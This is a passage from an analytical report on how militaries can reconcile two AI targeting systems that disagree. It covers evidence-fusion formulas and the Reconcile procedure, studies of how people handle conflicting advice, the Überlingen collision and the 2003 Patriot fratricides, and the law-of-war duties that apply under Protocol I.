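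Before paying for a second system, a buyer could test both on the same few thousand objects of known identity, including good decoys, and count how often both misidentify the same object. If each system is wrong 10% of the time and they share nearly all their errors, the second is mainly useful as a backup in case the first stops working.

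## Can software reconcile the two recommendations?

A force that keeps both systems still has to deal with targets in a single order. Software can combine two probabilities or two lists almost instantly, using any of many formulas. These formulas can give different answers from the same inputs because they rest on different assumptions about how the two systems' evidence is related. No formula can determine which system is right without outside information, such as a record of what similar objects turned out to be.

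A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two systems. A third system would break the tie on yes-or-no questions, but on questions with more possible answers, all three could give different answers.

### Combining two probabilities

Suppose System A gives a probability of 0.9 that a vehicle is a launcher and System B gives 0.4. In odds, these are 9 to 1 and 0.67 to 1. Three common formulas combine them as follows.

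| Method | Calculation | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 | 0.65 |
| Average of the log-odds | √(9 × 0.67) = 2.45 to 1 | 0.71 |
| Independent evidence, even prior | 9 × 0.67 = 6 to 1 | 0.86 |

If the force considers only vehicles above 0.7, this one passes under two of the formulas and fails under the third, so whoever chose the formula in effect decided whether it passed.

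The log-odds average gives more weight to extreme scores. If A's score had been 0.99 instead of 0.9, the plain average would have risen only from 0.65 to about 0.70, but the log-odds average would have risen from 0.71 to 0.89. An overconfident system can therefore dominate the result.

The right formula depends on where the scores came from. Suppose both systems score a vehicle at 0.8 after analyzing the same image. Both averages give 0.8, which is reasonable because the second score adds little information. Multiplying the odds counts the image twice and gives 0.94. But if A used a heat camera and B used radar, and their errors are independent, 0.94 is correct and the averages are too low.

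The independent-evidence formula also depends on the prior. If only one vehicle in ten is a launcher and both systems have accounted for that, B's 0.4 is four times the prior, so it is evidence for a launcher and an officer would be wrong to read it as a dissent. The combined probability is then 0.98, higher than either system's own.

### Certainty from a contradiction

Dempster's rule, another way to combine evidence, lets a system assign some of its belief to a group of answers, such as "launcher or crane", when it can't tell them apart. The rule multiplies the two systems' beliefs, discards combinations in which their answers contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), the rule is meant for independent and equally reliable sources.

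The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised an example in which the rule gives a strange answer. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* includes a version that is easy to adapt to vehicles. In the adapted example, System A assigns 0.9 to "launcher" and 0.1 to "crane", while System B assigns 0.9 to "fuel truck" and 0.1 to "crane".

| | B: fuel truck (0.9) | B: crane (0.1) |
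|---|---|---|
| A: launcher (0.9) | 0.81, contradictory | 0.09, contradictory |
| A: crane (0.1) | 0.09, contradictory | 0.01, both allow a crane |

The rule discards 0.99 of the total and rescales the remaining 0.01 to 1. The combined result is that the vehicle is certainly a crane, which each system rated as unlikely. The result would be the same if each system had given the crane only 0.01.

The problem arises because A assigns zero belief to "fuel truck" and B assigns zero to "launcher", so each rules out the other's top choice. If each system moved 0.01 of its belief from its own top choice to the other's, the combined belief in "crane" would fall from 1 to 0.36, and "launcher" and "fuel truck" would get 0.32 each. Software can avoid the worst case by never assigning a zero, but the result will still depend heavily on tiny probabilities that systems are likely to estimate badly.

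Researchers disagree about how much the example proves. *DSmT* mentions a reply by Haenni, who considered the example misleading, and objects that he solved a modified version of the problem. Several works that criticise Dempster's rule also propose replacements, which differ mainly in how they reassign the contradictory 0.99. Yager's rule assigns all of it to "unknown", as *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* explains. A rule by Dubois and Prade assigns 0.81 to "launcher or fuel truck" and 0.09 to each of the other two pairs. A staff would probably find the second result more useful, because it shows that the next photograph has to distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck.

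Another safeguard is to reject the result of Dempster's rule when the two sources conflict too much. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* points out that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. For the original scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the rule discards 58% of the total, and no theory determines whether that is too much.

### Merging positions and lists

Covariance intersection is a method for merging position estimates when nobody knows how much of their error is shared. Suppose each system locates a vehicle with a typical error of 100 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging the positions reduces the typical error to 71 metres. If both errors come from the same misaligned radar, the average is still off by 100 metres. Software that assumes the errors are independent would still report 71 metres, overstating its precision, while covariance intersection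 would report 100 metres.

The method can still improve on both estimates when each is more precise in a different direction. Suppose A's typical error is 20 metres north to south and 100 metres east to west, and B's is the reverse. Covariance intersection relies mostly on A for the north-south position and on B for the east-west position, and reports an error of about 28 metres in each direction, compared with about 20 if the errors were known to be independent. It won't overstate the precision, however strongly the errors are correlated, provided that neither system understates its own error and both are tracking the same vehicle.

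Ranked lists are harder to merge. A simple method gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for fourth.

| Target | A's place | B's place | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Command post | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Bridge | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Depot | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The merged list ranks the command post first, although neither system did. This might be a sensible compromise if the two lists were imperfect estimates of one correct order. But if A's weights suit a helicopter raid tonight and B's suit an offensive next week, a commander about to send the helicopters needs the radar destroyed first, and the merged list has moved it down. The merged list also doesn't show that one system ranked the radar first and the other last.

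It would be better to combine the systems' probabilities and then rank the targets once, using weights the commander has approved. If the two lists differ only because the systems use different weights, an averaging formula has no error to correct.

### Reporting only what both support

Software can also abstain, reporting only what both systems support and leaving the rest to people. The two lists above agree on one of the six comparisons, that the command post should come before the bridge, so the staff would have to decide the other five.

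Lockfisch and colleagues tested abstention on medical images. They put models into groups of two, five or ten and had each group give a diagnosis only when all its members agreed. The groups' diagnoses were right more often than those of single models, and two different groups usually agreed more often than two single models did. But the groups left some images undiagnosed, and on chest X-rays some errors remained because all the models made them.

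A hospital can send the undiagnosed images to a specialist. Similarly, a targeting staff can send the disputed objects to an analyst if the software displays them separately instead of dropping them.

### Correcting the systems with outcomes

All these methods leave the two systems unchanged, so the same conflict can recur tomorrow. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe a procedure called Reconcile that uses past disagreements to correct the forecasts. Suppose a force has 1,000 vehicles that both systems scored and whose identity it later verified. The procedure works like this:

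1. Find the vehicles on which the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen margin, such as 0.2. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share of the total, such as 5%.
2. Divide them into those that A scored higher and those that B scored higher.
3. Compare each system's average forecast in each group with the share that really were launchers. Suppose A scored 100 vehicles at 0.9, B scored them at 0.4, and 45 were launchers. A was off by 0.45 and B by 0.05.
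4. Correct the larger error, allowing for the size of the group. Here the software subtracts 0.45 from A's forecasts for those 100 vehicles, which brings them to 0.45.
5. Return to the first step with the corrected forecasts.

At least one system must be measurably wrong in any such group, because if the two averages are at least 0.2 apart, at least one of them must be 0.1 or more away from the true share.

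The procedure has to stop because each correction lowers the corrected system's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes (1 for a launcher, 0 for anything else). The reduction equals the group's share of all vehicles times the square of the error, which in the example is 0.1 × 0.45², or about 0.02.

There is also a minimum reduction. Let α be the smallest share of disputed vehicles that keeps the procedure going and ε the margin. One of the two groups contains at least half of the disputed vehicles, and one system is off by at least ε/2 there, so the score falls by at least α/2 × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. Roth and colleagues guarantee half of that, αε²/16, because their version rounds the corrections. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections can't exceed:

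(A's starting score + B's starting score) × 16 ÷ (αε²)

With α at 0.05, ε at 0.2 and both scores starting at 0.2, the limit is 3,200 corrections.

This qualifies the earlier finding that equally accurate models can disagree widely. When they do, at least one of them can still be made more accurate. Training can miss this improvement because it usually searches for the best model of one type, such as a decision tree of limited size, and the corrected model may not be of that type.

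Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement between the systems but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. If both systems give every vehicle under a net a 0.5 probability of being a launcher, and half of those vehicles are launchers, Reconcile makes no corrections, even though a better system might be able to distinguish the launchers from the other vehicles. A few disputed cases may also remain. Roth and colleagues suggest either referring these to a panel of experts, which is practical because there are few cases, or using the forecast more favourable to the person concerned.

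### How Reconcile performed in tests

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues published the first practical test three years later, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025). They ran the procedure 4,517 times on data about income, credit, crime, reoffending, house moves and commuting. They used pairs of models with similar accuracy whose forecasts differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. The theoretical limit averaged about 2,800 corrections, but every run finished within seven rounds. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and accuracy generally improved.

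Reconcile didn't always beat simpler methods. Behzad and colleagues also applied it to larger sets of models, one pair after another. Its squared error was about 0.03 lower than that of a majority vote. But for predicting crime rates, where they used a plain average instead of a vote, the average did better by 0.13. Reconcile was less affected by bad models. When the researchers replaced some models with random guessers, two or three of these could spoil the forecast from a vote or an average, while Reconcile stayed accurate as long as some good models remained.

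Haghighat and colleagues built a version that accepts a correction only if it reduces error on cases held back from training. Across four datasets, this version reduced the rate of disagreement among 25 models by 91% to 99.8%. It did much less for mistakes the models shared. A measure of how far forecasts were from the outcomes of similar cases improved by only 1% to 5%.

Researchers are also trying to prevent disagreement. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) aims for models that roughly agree once trained, without any later exchange between them. It considers models trained on data from the same source, but rival military suppliers may not share a source.

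### When better forecasts lead to worse decisions

Two systems can become more accurate and agree completely, yet recommend worse actions. Du, Ngo and Wu prove this with a small counterexample in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024). The version below has 100 fuel trucks and 100 launchers, and the force strikes anything that scores above 0.5.

| Vehicles | A's score before | B's score | A's score after Reconcile |
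|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fuel trucks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 launchers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Half of the 200 vehicles are launchers, which matches B's average score of 0.5. A's average is 0.3, so Reconcile adds 0.2 to all of A's scores. The two systems now agree exactly, and A's Brier score has improved from 0.40 to 0.36. But A recommended no strikes before the correction, and now it recommends striking all 100 trucks and none of the launchers.

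The example is extreme, since both systems score trucks above launchers, but it illustrates a real limitation of Reconcile, which corrects a group's average without accounting for the threshold at which a score leads to an action.

Du and colleagues therefore designed a version that looks for cases where the two models recommend different actions. It corrects the forecasts, then adjusts them again so that they give a fair estimate of the loss from each action. They tested it on everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions, where the choice was whether to treat the patient. It reduced the loss from the decisions more than Reconcile did, but improved the forecasts themselves less.

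Before software can reconcile the recommendations, someone has to specify how bad each kind of mistake is. A hospital has to compare treating a healthy patient with missing a cancer. A force would have to state how many missed launchers are as bad as one strike on a civilian truck, and that number can't be determined from outcome data.

### Scores and labels that mean the same thing

Every formula for combining probabilities treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability. Suppose the force checks 200 vehicles that A scored at 0.9 and finds that only 140 were launchers, so A's 0.9 should be read as 0.7. With B still at 0.4, the plain average becomes 0.55, the log-odds average 0.56 and the independent-evidence figure 0.61. All three are now below the 0.7 threshold, so checking A's calibration matters more here than the choice of formula. The force may need to repeat the check whenever it fits a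 new camera.

Both systems also have to define their labels the same way. If A's "launcher" covers any vehicle that fires rockets and B's covers only anti-aircraft launchers, 0.9 and 0.4 may both be correct, and their average means nothing. Engineers could fix this by agreeing on one list of definitions, as the US services tried to do with their shared air picture.

The published counts of Maven's users and strikes don't show whether its scores are calibrated.

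### The shortage of verified outcomes

Calibration and Reconcile both require finding out later what each object was. A weather forecaster can check tomorrow's forecast by tomorrow night, but a force that destroys a vehicle from the air may have only a picture of burnt metal, and the two sides in the conflict may give opposite accounts of what it hit.

Official accounts can also be wrong at first. On 29 August 2021 a US drone struck a car in Kabul that the military believed was carrying explosives for an attack on the airport. Senior officers defended the strike. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, acknowledged that the strike was a mistake and that it had killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and as many as seven children. Software that used the first account as its outcome data would have counted a forecast of "hostile vehicle" as correct for 19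 days. Most strikes get far less scrutiny than this one, which journalists investigated closely.

A force may also have outcomes mostly for vehicles it chose to attack. If it strikes only where both systems agree, it will learn least about the disputed objects, which are the ones Reconcile needs data on. It could instead pick some disputed objects at random and send a patrol or a different sensor to identify them without a strike. In exercises with real vehicles and decoys, it would know for certain what each object was, though an enemy may hide its vehicles differently.

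A large disagreement takes few checks to settle. If A gives vehicles of a certain type a 0.9 probability of being launchers and B gives them 0.4, A predicts 18 launchers in a sample of 20 and B predicts 8, so verifying 20 vehicles would usually show which forecast is closer. The force would need to verify around 400 to separate forecasts of 0.65 and 0.55 about as reliably. Reconcile's theoretical guarantee requires far more, something like 200,000 verified cases with the margins used above, ignoring smaller factors. In practice, Haghighat and colleagues worked with about 1,200 for their smallest dataset.

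A dispute about value may have no verifiable outcome. If the force strikes the radar first, it cannot find out what would have happened if it had struck the depot first.

### Replaying recorded data

Even without verified outcomes, engineers can find out why two systems disagree by feeding both the same recorded data and then changing one thing at a time. Suppose A and B conflicted on 200 objects. When both use the same site records, 80 of the conflicts disappear. Matching the thresholds removes another 50, and matching the weights removes 40. The remaining 30 probably come from the models themselves. These counts depend somewhat on the order of the changes, because a conflict with two causes disappears only after the engineers have fixed both.

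A replay can't reproduce everything. If B had been in control last week, it might have sent the drone to a different valley, and the recording has no video of that valley. Engineers also need the original sensor data, because finished tracks include one system's decisions about which sightings belong together.

The replay is only possible if each system keeps a log. For every recommendation, the log should include:

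- the software and model version, with the full question and standing instructions if it used a language model
- the threshold, the weights and the date of the reference data
- the scores of objects that fell below the threshold
- what the other system recommended, what the staff decided and what the object turned out to be

Suppliers may resist recording some of this because it could expose how their products work, so it makes sense for a buyer to put the requirement in the contract. The published results of the Air Force's DASH and MASH experiments don't show whether US forces replay operational data through two fielded systems.

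### Thirty days to field a new model

US policy leaves little time for such comparisons when a new AI model comes out. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, within 30 days of their release. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that aren't set by statute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also mandated deployment within a month. It called for reliable and controllable AI, but didn't name an office to ensure this or direct funding to the work.

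The rule may not affect the image detectors or ranking formulas in a targeting system, which aren't general-purpose models. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a Washington Post report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If that is accurate, a language model helped set the order of targets, and each model that replaces it could change that order.

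Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon hasn't expanded its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match the increase from one cleared supplier of frontier models to eight. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They describe the removal of old barriers as long overdue and don't oppose faster adoption. Their article is a commentary, though, and some of the Pentagon's testing may be classified.

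Thirty days is also short compared with the time it takes to verify outcomes. By the time a force has checked enough disputed objects to correct a model, it may already have replaced that model, and corrections that suited the old version could make the new one worse.

One partial solution is to run the new version silently beside the old one during the 30 days. For yes-or-no judgements, analysts could learn which version is more accurate by verifying only the conflicts. If the new version is right about 40 of 60 conflicts, for example, it has made 20 fewer mistakes than the old one. To find mistakes that both versions make, analysts would also have to check a random sample of the vehicles on which the versions agree.

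## How do people respond when two advisers disagree?

Software that reports only the targets that both systems support leaves the disputed ones to a person. An officer who sees that System A ranks a radar first and System B ranks a depot first could check the evidence again, follow one system or ignore both.

Conflicting advice might plausibly make people check more carefully, or choose the adviser that confirms their first view. Under time pressure, they might follow the more confident or more familiar adviser. Researchers have tested parts of these claims with film reviews, used cars and pictures of aircraft. None of the experiments described here gave a military staff two targeting systems. In some, a machine disagreed with a person, and people may respond differently when two machines disagree.

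### A machine against a person

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people online to judge whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw recommendations from an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups also saw another person's judgement, which agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

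Second opinions made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, people accepted 12 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers but rejected 6 points more of its right ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain in accuracy (12 × 0.25 = 3 points) was smaller than the loss (6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points). None of the three groups given second opinions differed significantly in accuracy from people who saw only the AI. At these rates, a second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time.

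People who received second opinions that often conflicted with the AI took longer to decide, but this is weak evidence that they checked more carefully. The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, which is less than nine seconds for each review of almost 300 words. Most participants can't have read the reviews properly, so we can learn little from the experiment about how a careful analyst would handle a conflict.

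In another experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues gave some participants a button for requesting a second opinion. Just over a third of them ever used it. The most promising result came from 31 people who used the button and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and didn't reject significantly more of its right answers. People may request a second opinion more often when the AI is wrong, but the evidence for that was marginal.

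### Two or more machines

In a further experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model. This label didn't significantly change how much people relied on the first AI. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw none. But people had written the opinions labelled as AI, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would handle a real second model's mistakes.

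In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used real models and asked 260 people to make 50 predictions each about strangers' incomes, reoffending or speed dates. Participants gave a first answer, saw the predictions of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases, but not the same 70%, which is an example of predictive multiplicity.

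Using three AIs instead of one improved accuracy in two of the three tasks, from about 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating. Using five AIs brought no significant improvement over using one. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the majority answer of the five AIs switched to it.

| Split among the five AIs | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
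| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When five AIs split 3–2, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and their confidence fell significantly in two of the three tasks. Their accuracy did improve after 4–1 splits, and after 2–1 splits among three AIs, which gave them a clear majority to follow. The 3–2 split is probably the closest comparison for a staff with only two systems.

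Disagreement within a single system had even less effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Half the participants saw all three verdicts, and the others saw only the combined one. The researchers chose cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed.

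| | Saw combined verdict only | Saw all three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and specifications agreed: accepted right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Photographs and specifications agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Photographs and specifications conflicted: accepted right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Photographs and specifications conflicted: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

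People accepted more advice, good and bad, when they saw that the advisers agreed, but seeing a conflict changed almost nothing. A staff that displays two systems side by side might therefore become less critical of targets on which the systems agree. Mishra and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts, and the combined verdict made each conflict easy to resolve. An officer with Systems A and B might not have a combined verdict.

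The first claim is therefore only partly right. Disagreement can make people slower and less confident, but in these experiments it didn't reliably help them work out which adviser was wrong.

### Paying for a second aid

A second aid can still improve decisions if it adds new information. In *Choose and Use*, Ben Yaakov and Meyer (2024) asked 75 engineering students to play a physician deciding which patients needed treatment. The students saw a number describing each patient's condition and could spend points on up to two automated aids. For one group, both aids provided new information, while for the other, one aid only repeated information the students already had from the number.

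The students' purchases didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the redundant aid wasn't worth its price. Those who bought two informative aids averaged 77 points, compared with 66 for those who bought one informative and one redundant aid. They also reported a higher workload. Ben Yaakov and Meyer suggest that conflicting information may have caused the extra work, but they didn't measure conflict separately.

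Even with two informative aids, the students scored below the 84.5 points that the researchers' model predicted for ideal use. They also received feedback after every decision, which a targeting staff rarely gets. A force that buys a second system for its new sensor may benefit less than a technical test would predict, because its officers have to combine the results themselves.

### Whether distrust spreads

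If System B often mistakes trucks for launchers, a staff might also start to doubt System A. In 2010, Keller and Rice used a simulated flight task to test whether doubt about one aid spreads to another. Participants kept a marker on a moving target while automated aids helped them monitor gauges. When one aid was perfect and another was unreliable, participants treated the perfect aid much like the unreliable one. They seemed to judge the aids as one system.

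The film-review experiment suggests that people can also carry doubt from one case to the next. Even when the second opinion agreed with the AI's wrong answer, people followed that answer less often than people who saw no second opinion. They may have remembered earlier disagreements and trusted the AI less in general. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that people judged the AI's accuracy by the overall rate of agreement.

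Some of this caution may be reasonable. If A and B share site records and B reveals an error in them, the staff have good reason to doubt A as well. But if B's problem comes from a faulty camera that A doesn't use, the staff would lose useful advice by discounting both.

### Choosing the adviser that agrees

The results from panels of five AIs fit the second claim. There were only two possible answers, so when three AIs disagreed with a participant's first answer, the other two agreed with it. In that case, participants kept their first answer 70% to 79% of the time. When all five AIs disagreed, participants kept it 12% to 35% of the time.

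However, Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign the splits at random, and the cases that divide AIs may also be the ones where people have good reason to keep their first answer. A 3–2 majority is also weak evidence. If the AIs' errors were independent, it would be about as reliable as one AI that is right 70% of the time, only slightly better than the participants' own first answers, which were right 64% of the time. Participants may also have kept their first answers because they were reluctant to change them, regardless of the two AIs that agreed.

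Students who could buy decision aids showed no clear preference for confirmation. In the group offered a redundant aid, those who bought only one aid split evenly between the redundant and the informative one in the two blocks before the last. In the last block, 73% chose the informative one, but the percentages could come from as few as 11 people.

Whether advice confirms what people already believe may affect how closely they examine it more than which adviser they pick. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice, cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. An officer who already believes that the radar matters most might accept System A's list without noticing that A relied on an old site record. Asking officers for their own ranking before they see either list would at least let a force measure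 how often this happens.

### Cadets and a ten-second limit

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is relying on it too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared both in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries. They restricted the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

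Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from one adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

Cadets changed their answers 14% of the time after receiving advice, and the public 23%. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The public may have had more reason to take advice, because they identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, about what guessing would achieve, while cadets identified 77%. But the difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and experience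 with AI.

The researchers attribute the cadets' better results partly to military education, but their design can't confirm this. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets differ from other students in more than training. Cadets also lack the years of experience with a particular system that an officer might have.

The reported rates of algorithm aversion, about 45% in both samples, are probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, but their totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the totals seem to include rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The figures don't establish that either group was more prone to aversion than to automation bias.

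On the third claim, cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Among the public, neither description made a significant difference. Because the researchers told participants about the testing, switching more often for a well-tested adviser could reflect sensible judgement, which is different from following whichever adviser sounds more confident. The experiment can't show that time pressure pushes people towards one of two advisers, because all participants worked under a time limit and none received two conflicting recommendations.

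### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller working two stations alone noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-warning devices in the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

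The Boeing's crew followed their device's instruction. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that their device was calling for a climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. Both aircraft were now descending, and the controller, who didn't know about the devices' instructions, repeated his own. The aircraft collided about 43 seconds after he first told the Tupolev to descend, killing all 71 people on both planes.

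Germany's air-accident investigators reported in 2004 that the rules and manuals on conflicts between controllers and collision-avoidance devices were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described following the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and treated the device as an additional aid. In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, one of two Japan Airlines crews had followed a controller instead of its device, and the aircraft narrowly missed each other. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow the device even if a controller contradicts it.

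The crew noticed the conflict and still made the wrong choice, which suggests that noticing a conflict is not enough. The choice fits the claim that people under pressure follow the more familiar adviser, but the crew may instead have done what its manual suggested, and one accident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The comparison with Systems A and B is limited because the conflict was between a machine and a person. The two devices had also exchanged signals so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend, which made it safest for both crews to obey them. There is usually no equivalent reason to favor one of two separately built targeting systems, so a commander's rule for which to follow would need some other basis. The pilots also had less than a minute and couldn't stop in mid-air, whereas a targeting staff can often postpone a strike and look again.

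### The Patriot losses of 2003

US Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its two crew. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

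The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Britain's board of inquiry found in 2004 that the software's criteria covered many such missiles worldwide and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal also failed to register as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture.

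Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that there had been about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles. If software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would make about four such errors, compared with the nine engagements of real missiles.

The Tornado loss fits automation bias, although a crew that follows its training isn't necessarily showing a personal bias. The opposite failure occurred in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, a case Kahn and colleagues cite. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

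The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had only one system's recommendation, so the case can't show whether they would have heeded a second. A second system with the same broad missile criteria might have agreed with the first, but one that received the wider air picture might have given the crew a reason to hold fire.

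## What does the law of war require when the systems conflict?

The law of war places duties on the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, and those duties are the same whether the staff has one system, two or none. The law has no rule about which of two systems a commander should follow. A conflict between Systems A and B matters legally when it gives the people responsible for the attack information relevant to one of their duties.

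The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, takes a similar view of decision-support software in general. According to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, people may consider a system's output but must judge for themselves whether a target is lawful, and they remain responsible for that judgement.

### The duties in Protocol I

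The main text, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building doesn't qualify merely because an army used it ten years ago.

A conflict between two systems can touch four duties:

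- Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (Article 57(2)(a)(i)).
- They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage (Article 57(2)(a)(iii)). This is the rule of proportionality.
- Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive (Article 57(2)(b)).
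- In case of doubt, they must consider a person a civilian (Article 50(1)). They must also presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is not in military use (Article 52(3)).

Many states read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A staff with three days to plan a strike can therefore do more to verify a target than an air-defence crew with one minute.

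The duty to cancel continues after approval. Suppose a commander approves a strike at 10:00, and at 10:05 System A receives a new site record and relabels the target as civilian. "Becomes apparent" sets a higher threshold than "doubt", so one late change of label might not require cancellation. But if the staff can still delay the strike for ten minutes to check the record, doing so is probably a feasible precaution.

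### The American position

The United States and Iran both signed Protocol I but never ratified it. Some of its rules still bind them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend attacks among the customary rules that apply to the war in Iran.

The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. As Lawfare explains, the 2023 revision describes a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected. The presumption no longer applies when the information available at the time indicates that the person or object is a military objective.

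The manual and the Protocol therefore start with similar rules, but neither gives a percentage threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. Two allies could reach different legal conclusions about the same disagreement between A and B.

### What the systems disagree about

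| Subject of the conflict | Example | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A labels a compound a food warehouse, and B labels it an army depot | Decides whether anyone may attack it at all |
| Type of military object | A reports a launcher, and B reports an army fuel truck | Both are normally lawful targets, but the military advantage may differ |
| Expected civilian harm | A expects 2 civilian deaths, and B expects 15 | May decide whether the attack is proportionate |
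| Priority | A puts an enemy radar first, and B puts an army fuel depot first | Usually none |

Conflicting estimates of civilian harm affect whether an attack is proportionate only if one estimate is excessive for the expected advantage and the other is not. The attack is proportionate on either estimate if 15 deaths would not be excessive, and unlawful on either if even two would be. Otherwise, the staff has to find out why the estimates differ. Perhaps B counted the families in the building next door. The Protocol's presumption covers status only, so no rule obliges a commander to adopt the higher estimate automatically, but he can't choose the lower one just because it permits the strike.

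The order in which a force attacks lawful targets is mostly a military question. Article 57(3) makes an exception when several military objectives would offer a similar advantage and the attacker can choose between them. The attacker must then choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. For example, destroying either a bridge outside a town or a depot inside it might halt the same tank column. If A ranks the depot first and B ranks the bridge first, the law favours the bridge. The United States has said that this duty isn't absolute, because it applies only when a choice is possible.

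A difference in ranking can also hide a conflict over a target's legal status. If system B ranked a target last because it classified the site as a possible school, staff who treat this as a difference in priorities will miss the question of whether the target may lawfully be attacked.

### Does a second system's dissent create legal doubt?

Protocol I doesn't mention software, and no international court appears to have decided whether one system's conflicting recommendation amounts to doubt. There are serious arguments on both sides.

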